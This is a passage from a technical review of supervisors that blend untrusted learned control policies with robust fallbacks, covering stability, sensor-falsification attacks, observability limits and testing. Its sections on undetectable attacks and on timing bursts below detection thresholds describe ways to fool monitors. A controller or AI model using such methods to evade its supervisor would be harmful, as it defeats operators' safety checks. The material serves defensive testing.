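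When forecasts are partly right, the gradual weight can do better than any choice between the two pure policies. Suppose every forecast is 2 metres when the true push is 1 metre. Following the forecast and ignoring it both leave the drone 1 metre off, so either policy has a total cost of 100. The gradual rule settles at λ = 0.5, which cancels the wind exactly, and its total cost is about 1.

### Why averaging two good controllers can fail

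The drone example is safe in one respect because it has a single state variable. If one controller multiplies a deviation by 0.5 each step and another by −0.5, any average of them also shrinks it. With two variables this is no longer guaranteed. Take two deviations, x and y, and two controllers:

- Controller 1 produces new x = 4y and new y = 0.
- Controller 2 produces new x = 0 and new y = 4x.

From x = y = 1, the first controller leads to (4, 0) and then (0, 0), and the second to (0, 4) and then (0, 0). Each removes any deviation within two steps. Averaging them equally gives new x = 2y and new y = 2x, so the deviations grow from (1, 1) to (2, 2), (4, 4) and (8, 8). This happens because x and y each now depend on the other's previous value, a loop that either controller alone would break by setting one of them to zero.

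Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, state a general result for systems with several state variables and enough controls to move each of them independently. For any weight strictly between 0 and 1 and almost any first controller, there is a second controller that is stable alone but makes the mixture unstable. The theorem excludes only a first controller that removes every deviation in one step. It should also exclude a stable first controller that multiplies all deviations by the same factor, because mixing it with any other stable controller always gives a stable mixture. The proof leaves this case out.

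Averaging can also fail without any instability. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average may go straight into it.

### A weight that only falls

The 2022 remedy starts by giving the untrusted policy full weight, then lowers that weight, λ, by at least a fixed amount at every step. The weight can fall faster if a regression like the 2021 one gives a lower value, but it never rises. It stops falling only if the system reaches its target exactly. Otherwise, the robust controller, an LQR designed from a rough linear model, soon determines the actions alone.

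Li and colleagues proved that deviations then decay exponentially in the long run if the true system is close enough to linear, but the deviations can grow a great deal first. In the two-variable example, if λ, the weight on controller 1, falls by 0.1 per step, the largest deviation grows from 1 to about 380 by the tenth step and vanishes on the eleventh. An immediate switch would have removed it in two steps, so a designer with a hard safety limit also needs the trigger set.

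The cost guarantee is also weaker than in the linear case. It holds only if the untrusted policy is close to optimal, so it doesn't limit the cost of following a bad one.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a SAC policy for a simulated station with five chargers, using records from an electric-vehicle charging site from May to August 2019. They then tested it on data from before, during and after the main COVID-19 disruption. The table shows average total rewards.

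| Test period | SAC alone | Adaptive mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The mixture lost some reward in familiar conditions and gained more when drivers' habits changed. But the comparison doesn't include the LQR on its own. If the LQR also earned about 1,950 in 2021, mixing did not improve on it that year.

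The team also balanced a pole on a cart, using an LQR whose model assumed twice the true masses. When the pole started at a large angle, two of four pre-trained policies became unstable, but the mixture still stabilized the pole.

### Advice that comes with a value estimate

All of these methods need a way to judge the untrusted policy. Many learned policies already contain one, because they estimate the total future cost of each action, called its Q-value, and choose the action with the lowest estimate. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) asked whether a supervisor can do better with these Q-values than with the suggested actions alone. They studied Markov decision processes whose costs and dynamics may change over time.

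Their algorithm, PROP, starts from the robust action and moves towards the untrusted one by at most a set radius. When PROP is given only the two policies' actions, the radius is λ times the distance between them, which gives the same weighted average as before. If the robust policy's ratio is at most ROB and the largest possible action has size D, PROP's consistency is 1 plus a term proportional to (1 − λ)D, and its robustness is ROB plus a term proportional to λD. The paper proves that this version of PROP can't substantially improve both at once.

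With Q-values, the supervisor can calculate nearly the same quantity as the advantage in MLAH, with costs in place of rewards:

δ = cost just paid + estimated cost from here on − earlier estimate

A positive δ therefore means the step went worse than expected. PROP adds up these differences and shrinks the radius in proportion to their sum. If the two actions are 2 units apart and each unit of δ removes 0.1, a δ of 5 cuts the radius to 1.5, so the untrusted action gets a weight of 75 per cent.

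According to the paper's main theorem, this version is 1-consistent, and its robustness approaches ROB as runs get longer. That would remove the trade-off, but the rule as written has a gap because it shrinks the radius only when costs exceed the estimate. Suppose the robust action costs 1 per step and the untrusted one 5, while the Q-values predict 10 per step for the untrusted action and slightly more for the robust one. Every step then costs 5 less than estimated, so the radius never shrinks and the supervisor keeps incurring a cost of 5. Using the absolute size of δ would fix this example, but it would also shrink the radius in response to ordinary randomness, which makes δ fluctuate even when the Q-values are exact.

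The broader idea is still useful because a policy that outputs its predictions along with its actions is easier to check than one that outputs only actions. The main paper is purely theoretical, so how much this helps in practice is unknown.

### A tight bound for the linear case

In *Learning-Augmented Control*, Li (2025) returns to forecasts and extends the method to nonlinear systems with limits on states and actions. The controller mixes the untrusted forecast with a cautious default forecast, then uses the mixture to plan an action. Li proves that the planner can always find an action within the limits, but this result follows mostly from the assumption that an action that is safe under one possible disturbance is safe under all of them.

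The weight is updated gradually, as in the drone example, but with a delay. A plan that looks k steps ahead can be scored only k steps later, so each weight is an update of the one from k steps before. Unlike the 2021 bound, the new bound has no term for variation over time.

For linear systems, Li gives upper and lower bounds on the competitive ratio that match up to constant factors:

1 + c₁ · V/OPT ≤ competitive ratio ≤ 1 + c₂ · V/OPT

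V measures the difference between the actual disturbances and the forecasts after multiplying all the forecasts by the best single λ. If the forecasts are always twice as large as the disturbances, V is zero. If they are unrelated to the disturbances, V is about as large as the disturbances themselves.

Zhao and colleagues call a trade-off tight only if a lower bound in the same model rules out anything better. Li states the lower bound for every policy, but the proof covers only controllers that use one fixed λ throughout. The proof also requires at least as many independent controls as state variables, but the robot in the paper's linear experiment has four state variables and only two controls.

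That robot had to follow a looping path for 200 steps. In the middle third of the run, an attacker added large errors to the forecasts on two of every five steps. The controller that relied on the forecasts became unstable. Li's controller cut λ to nearly zero and performed similarly to an LQR that did not use forecasts. Its normalised total cost of 22.9 was the lowest of the four controllers tested.

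This attack's timing happened to suit the method. The delay was five steps and the attack repeated every five steps, so under the published update rule, each step's weight depended only on earlier steps at the same point in the cycle. During the attack, the weights for attacked steps therefore came from other attacked steps, and those for clean steps came from clean steps. An attack that repeated every six steps would be a fairer test.

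### What changes when the attacker falsifies the state

The guarantees in all four control studies concern wrong forecasts or bad advice. They assume that the controller observes the state correctly, and Li leaves imperfect observation for future work.

The one-line drone shows why this matters. Suppose the forecasts are perfect, but an attacker adds 60 metres to every position reading. The drone corrects the position it reads, so it ends each second at

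−60 + w − λŵ

The weight λ affects only the forecast, not the 60 metres. In the general control law, the term −Kx also acts at full strength for any value of λ.

Learning λ doesn't help either. The drone works out the wind by comparing successive positions, and a constant shift cancels out of that comparison. The forecasts look perfect except at the moment the shift begins, so λ stays at or returns to 1, and the drone reads a position of zero while it hovers 60 metres away.

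The results do carry over when the attack reaches only the forecasts, such as a weather feed or the routes that other drones announce. They can also help if the robust policy and the supervisor have a trusted sensor and only the standard policy reads the attacked one. In both cases, the standard policy's action is bad advice, and PROP's robustness result for actions alone still applies because it doesn't depend on why the advice is bad. The 2022 stability theorem does not carry over directly, because it assumes that the untrusted policy's error shrinks to zero as the system nears its target, and a constant false shift violates that assumption.

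Mixing limits the immediate error even if both policies read the same false observation. Suppose the attack can change the standard policy's action by up to 1 unit and the robust policy's by up to 0.1. At λ = 0.3, the mixed action changes by at most 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.37. This limit applies to a single step and does not guarantee stability over many steps. A supervisor could lower λ as its detection signal rises, but none of these studies tested this.

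## Checking the supervisor against an attacker who targets it

Most attackers in the studies of switching targeted the policy. An attacker who knows about the supervisor may prefer to target it instead, either to keep it from switching during an attack or to make it switch when nothing is wrong. To resist, the supervisor first needs readings that still contain enough information to work out the true state.

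### Three sensors, one of them false

Suppose three exact sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and the attacker controls at most one of them. If the sensors read 10, 10 and 40 metres, the distance must be 10 metres, because any other distance would mean that at least two readings were false. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 40 metres, no software can determine which reading is false, because the readings would be the same either way.

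In general, a supervisor needs 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to withstand q false ones.

The supervisor also has to combine the readings in a way that one false reading cannot distort. Suppose two sensors read 10 metres and an attacker who controls a third wants the result to be 40. If the supervisor averages the readings, the attacker can succeed by reporting 100 metres instead of 40. A majority vote would still give 10.

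### The general condition

Few machines have three copies of every sensor, but different sensors can often substitute for one another. For example, speed can be calculated from successive positions. Engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over a period of time, together with the commands, determine its state.

Al-Eryani extended the counting rule to supervisors of linear systems. The theorem assumes exact measurements, a fallback that takes over without delay, and a supervisor that switches only once the state has left the trigger set. The attacker can send any values on up to q measurement channels and can influence the standard policy. Under these assumptions, the supervisor can guarantee safety if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q channels are removed.

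The "if" half of the proof works like the majority vote. Suppose two states could both explain the readings. Under each explanation, at most q channels were attacked, so at most 2q were attacked under one or the other. On all the other channels, the two states predict the same readings. Those channels are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same. The supervisor therefore knows the true state, and the usual Simplex argument applies.

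The "only if" half is easiest to follow in Al-Eryani's main example, a mobile network with six cells in a ring, numbered 0 to 5. The readings of each cell's load come from phones, which an attacker can own. Cells 0 and 3, on opposite sides of the ring, each also have a trusted counter inside the base station, which makes eight channels in all.

Now suppose that load rises in cells 1 and 2 and falls by the same amount in cells 4 and 5. Cell 0 lies between cells 1 and 5, and cell 3 lies between cells 2 and 4, so the effects on both cancel and their load stays normal. An attacker who controls the channels of cells 1 and 2 reports normal load there. The supervisor sees low load in cells 4 and 5 and nothing unusual elsewhere, which has two possible explanations:

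- The attacker is hiding a rise in cells 1 and 2.
- The attacker is falsifying the readings from cells 4 and 5, and the whole network is normal.

Under each explanation, the attacker has corrupted two channels. The readings follow the same pattern at every step, so waiting for more doesn't show which explanation is correct. A supervisor that switches only when the state is outside the trigger set can't switch here, because in the normal case the state is still inside it. The load can then exceed the safety limit undetected.

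Any pattern of this kind appears on at least four of the eight channels. An attacker who controls one channel can't hide it, so this network tolerates one corrupted channel but not two.

### What the theorem assumes

The attack also requires a way to bring the network into the hidden pattern, so the "only if" half assumes that the pattern is reachable. In the six-cell ring, the standard policy could produce the pattern when at least three cells had an actuator, but not when only one or two did. The assumption failed in five of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani tried.

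Such a failure gives an operator little reassurance. If an ordinary disturbance produced the pattern instead, a fallback with the same actuators couldn't remove it either, unless the pattern died away by itself.

The "only if" half of the theorem still holds with measurement noise, because if two states produce identical readings, adding the same noise to both leaves the readings identical. The "if" half holds only for exact measurements. With unbounded noise, no finite set of readings identifies the state with certainty, so the supervisor can no longer guarantee safety at every step.

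The attacker in the theorem also targets the same channels throughout. According to Al-Eryani, an attacker who switches from one set of channels to another can defeat some systems that withstand attacks on a fixed set. Al-Eryani leaves that case to a companion paper.

### Acting on the worst state that fits the data

When several states fit the readings, the supervisor needs a rule for handling the whole set. Al-Eryani compared five such rules in a simulation of the ring, with two corrupted channels and the faster of the two growth rates. As before, a deviation of 1 means overload.

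| What the supervisor acts on | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| One state that fits the data, selected by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| A least-squares estimate, a kind of average | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Any disagreement among the states that fit | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| The worst state that fits | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The worst state that fits, without correcting for old readings | 18.5 | Step 18 |

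The supervisor is safest when it acts on the worst state consistent with the observations. The true state is always one of these candidate states, so the worst candidate is at least as bad as the true state. If the worst candidate lies inside the trigger set, the true state does too. Switching at any disagreement is also safe, but in this run it gave up the standard policy eight steps earlier, when no candidate was near the boundary.

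The guarantee depends on q, the number of corrupted channels the designer allows for. If q is two and the attacker corrupts three, the true state may not be among the candidates.

The least-squares result is too favorable because all five rules faced the same attack, which Al-Eryani designed to create two explanations rather than to mislead an average. The example of the three distance sensors shows that an attacker who targets an average can shift it far by corrupting a single channel. A fair comparison would test each supervisor against an attack designed to mislead it.

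Noise increases the number of states that fit, and with it the number of unnecessary switches. Suppose the designer wants the standard policy to run undisturbed while the deviation is below τ₀, and the fallback to take over at τ. Al-Eryani showed that this is possible exactly when

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

Here v is the largest total noise in one observation window. The margin γ measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant state must show up in the readings, even after removing the 2q channels that reveal it best. In one example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the condition holds for v up to about 0.046. Above that level, the supervisor stays safe as long as its noise limit is correct, but it may interrupt normal operation.

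If the noise sometimes exceeds v, the supervisor may wrongly exclude the true state. The designer then has to measure how often this happens and report safety as a probability.

### Tolerating more corrupted channels

A supervisor doesn't always need the full state. If the operator cares only about the total load on the network, the hidden pattern is harmless, because it adds as much load in two cells as it removes from two others. The six-cell ring then tolerates three corrupted channels instead of one. It tolerates two if only one cell matters, but still only one if three neighbouring cells matter.

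Judging safety by total load alone raised the tolerable number of channels in 78 per cent of 32 networks of different shapes and sizes, with a median gain of four channels. It never helped in one-way chains. The operator also has to be honest about what counts as safe, because a limit on total load does not help callers in a single overloaded cell.

Trusted sensors can make a much larger difference. With three trusted counters, the ring has nine channels. If the attacker could corrupt any of them, the supervisor would tolerate two corrupted channels. But an attacker who owns only phones can't reach the counters, and here the three counters are enough to determine the state by themselves. The supervisor can therefore tolerate corruption of all six phone-based channels in the network.

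Two counters can be enough to detect the hidden pattern if they are in neighbouring cells, because at least one of them will detect it. Counters in cells 0 and 3 both miss it, so spreading sensors out is the wrong choice in this ring. The right placement may differ in another network, so Al-Eryani recommends calculating it.

When the model comes from recorded data, the calculation can overstate how many channels are tolerable. Hidden patterns depend on effects that cancel exactly, and a small modelling error means those effects no longer cancel in the model. Fitting the model to 400 samples, with an error of 0.14 per cent, raised the calculated number of tolerable channels from one to three, but the real network still tolerated only one. Counting a pattern as visible only if its margin was at least 0.001 restored the correct answer.

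Modelling errors hinder the attacker too. The falsified readings revealed the attack in 92 per cent of trials when the attacker's model had an error of 1 per cent, and in 76 per cent when the error was 0.5 per cent.

Comparing reports from several controllers is a poor substitute for a trusted sensor. Al-Eryani tested a trust score for five software agents that read some of the same channels. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under attack, every agent reasoned correctly from false readings, and no score fell below 0.48 while the deviation grew to 35 times the overload limit.

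### Forcing the fallback

Even with the best rule, an attacker who can push the real state to the trigger radius, in a direction that the readings don't determine, can force a switch to the fallback at any time. The supervisor replaces a hidden safety failure with a visible loss of service, which is better but still harmful.

The damage from a forced switch depends on the fallback. In the break-even example, if an attacker forces a switch to the robust policy but doesn't alter its readings, the operator loses the clean gap of 15. If the fallback is a controlled stop, the same attacker shuts the machine down.

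A limit on takeovers makes this worse in one respect, because an attacker who forces a few alarms can keep the standard policy out of use until a person resets the counter. The operator should decide in advance who can reset it and how quickly.

An attacker can also make the network unsafe without falsifying observations. In the radio network, someone with enough phones can create real load, which the supervisor measures correctly. Al-Eryani simulated this with extra calls and data sessions in one cell. The network stayed safe with up to two extra sessions per period and became unsafe with five. The supervisor switched correctly in both cases, but the fallback wasn't strong enough for the higher load, so more accurate detection would not have helped.

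### When no detector can beat chance

Al-Eryani's two explanations produce identical readings. A similar limit applies to random data. If falsified and genuine readings have the same probability distribution over time, including how they respond to the controller's actions, no detector that uses only those readings can do better than guessing. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard statistical result to learned controllers.

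A detector's alarms depend only on the data it receives, so if the data look the same with and without an attack, alarms are equally frequent in both cases. A detector that raises an alarm in 5 per cent of normal runs will therefore catch only 5 per cent of such attacks. In the break-even formulas, α and β then add up to 1, so switching can never outperform the better of the two policies alone.

Staying undetectable limits the damage an attacker can do. In a small example by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an unrestricted attack reduced the controller's expected reward from 1 to 0, while a perfectly undetectable one reduced it to 1/6, which is still a severe loss.

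The result covers one stream of readings. A trusted sensor adds a second stream, and a secret signal in the commands changes what a genuine response looks like. Observed reward can also help if the attacker can't influence it. Havens and colleagues assume this, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker can influence the observed reward.

Falsifications that only just pass a detector can still do harm. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) points out that a drone can fly badly when its position estimator's consistency test accepts a false position. How badly it flies depends on how sharply the policy reacts to the resulting error. Testers should therefore measure the damage done by the falsifications the detector accepts, as well as the share it catches.

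### What the attackers were allowed to know

A test result means little without a description of the attacker. Some designers' assumption that outsiders can't learn much about the controller is a weak basis for security. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who could neither inspect nor query the controller, but had 20 recordings of safe runs and an environment to practise in. In 12 of 15 test conditions, the paper's attack caused more safety violations than any other method with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the controller's own estimates of reward and safety cost.

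Fan and colleagues found that the 2020 action penalty reduced the harm, but adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. The lesson for checking a supervisor is to assume that the attacker has a good copy of both policies.

The table compares the attackers in the main studies.

| Study | What the attacker could change | What the attacker knew or had | Aimed at the supervisor or detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
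| Havens and colleagues | Observations, but not the reward | Nothing about the policy in the main tests | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Every observation, within ε | The true state, the set of policies and the fact that the supervisor adapts | Yes, with an attack that stays the same |
| Panda and Guo | Every observation, or the drone's position | The policy's network in the PGD test; nothing in the position test | No |
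| Parameshwaran and colleagues | Camera images | Earlier recordings, but not the secret signal | No, apart from using genuine images |
| Li and colleagues, on traffic signals | Traffic sensor readings | The controller's answers to queries, but not its parameters | No, because the tests assume successful detection |
| Al-Eryani | Any values on up to q channels | An exact model of the system | Yes |
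| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Observations | The controller's behaviour in trial runs | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Every observation, within ε | 20 recorded runs and a practice environment | No |

Xiong and colleagues, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, also let an attacker target their detectors. But no switching study tested an attacker that both knew the switching rule and timed its attack to exploit it, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence.

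### An attacker who knows about the switch

Liu and colleagues give a useful starting point for a test. Their attacker knows which policies the supervisor can choose and expects it to find the best one. The attacker therefore looks for the attack ν that achieves

min over ν of max over ω of [ average J(π, ν), with π drawn according to ω ]

J is again the return, and ω is the probability of choosing each policy. The inner maximum is the supervisor's best response, and the attacker tries to make the return low even against that response.

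Suppose one attack leaves the standard policy with a return of 20 and the robust policy with 70, while another leaves them with 45 and 60. The first attack does more harm to the standard policy, but the second does more harm to a supervisor that finds the better policy, because it leaves the supervisor with 60 instead of 70. A test that uses only attacks trained against the standard policy would miss the second attack.

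However, this attacker's objective assumes that the attack stays the same long enough for the supervisor to settle on a policy. The attacker therefore does not exploit the runs in which the supervisor is still learning, or the delay before the supervisor switches back. A supervisor that switches policies within a run needs a stronger test, in which the attacker also knows the thresholds, counters and minimum stay and can react to whichever policy is in use.

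One way to build such an attacker is to train it by reinforcement learning against the complete supervisor, as SA-RL does against a single policy. The tester should train several attackers from different starting points, because a failed search for an attack can look like a good defence. The tester should then run the same attackers against the robust policy alone. If the supervisor earns less reward than the robust policy under the attacks that the operator expects, there is no reason to switch.

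### Random starts and intermittent attacks

An attack's start time can change the result. In the robot-arm study by Parameshwaran and colleagues, every replay started at step 60. The detector used four-step windows, so if the first window began at step 0, every replay started at the beginning of a window. Their statistical analysis also leaves out windows that contain both genuine and replayed images.

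Starting the attack at a random time removes this kind of accident. It also varies the robot's position and speed when the false readings begin, which probably matters more. If an attack is dangerous only when it starts in a particular 5 per cent of the run, 30 random starts will all miss that period about one time in five. The tester should also start attacks at regular intervals throughout the run, with extra starts near obstacles and wherever else the robot has little room to move.

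Attacks should also stop and start again. They did in the tests by Havens and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, but on schedules that did not depend on what the supervisor was doing. A follow-up to MLAH, *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), compared long and short attack periods in a small grid world. With long periods, the master agent could tell the two conditions apart and choose the right policy, although the process was sometimes unstable. With short periods, its choices were more stable, but rewards were lower and more variable.

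The most informative schedules are close to the supervisor's own time constants:

- Bursts slightly shorter than the detection delay, to measure how much harm an attack can do before the supervisor responds.
- Bursts one reading shorter than the number of consecutive alarms required. If the rule needs three alarms in a row, an attack on two of every three readings may never trigger it.
- Pauses slightly longer than the minimum stay and the required run of clear readings, so that the attack resumes just after the standard policy returns.
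- Repeating attacks with a range of periods, including some that don't fit evenly into the detector's window.

For each schedule, the tester should record the return, the largest deviation and the number of switches.

### Forced alarms and clean runs

A separate test should reward the attacker for time spent in the fallback policy instead of for crashes or lost return, so that the attacker tries to be detected. The tester looks for the smallest falsification that triggers a switch and measures how long the fallback then stays in control. If a half-second disturbance causes a ten-second takeover, each second of attack produces 20 seconds of disruption.

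The fallback must also be safe whenever the attacker chooses to trigger it. A controlled stop may be harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous in traffic. The tester should therefore force switches in the most dangerous situations, including during manoeuvres that need the standard policy's speed.

Limiting how much an attacker can falsify observations can make the supervisor less vulnerable to forced alarms. In Al-Eryani's reference network, the standard policy could keep running while the attacker influenced every phone-based channel, as long as the combined falsification on each channel over one observation window stayed below about 0.13, where overload is again 1. This kind of limit is often more useful to an operator than a count of corrupted channels, because the operator may be able to enforce it by capping how far a single report can move the total.

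The supervisor should also be tested on many runs with no attack. These should include sensor noise, missing readings, unusual but harmless situations and the start-up period. They should last as long as real service, since a detector that accumulates evidence may work well for two seconds and badly after an hour.

Thirty clean runs are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Parameshwaran and colleagues reported six false alarms in 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 8 and 39 per cent. A tester needs about 300 clean runs with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of runs contain one.
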